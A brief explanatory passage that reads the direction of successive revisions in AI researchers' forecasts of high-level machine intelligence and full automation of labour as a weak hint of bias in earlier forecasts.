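If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably biased. The last three revisions to the HLMI forecast all moved it earlier, by 1, 13 and 5 years. But three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely. The FAOL forecast first moved 28 years later, then 48 and 18 years earlier. The respondents also differed between waves, so the rule applies only loosely. So far, the revisions are a weak hint that researchers' HLMI forecasts have been too late, and two or three more in the same direction would make it a strong one.
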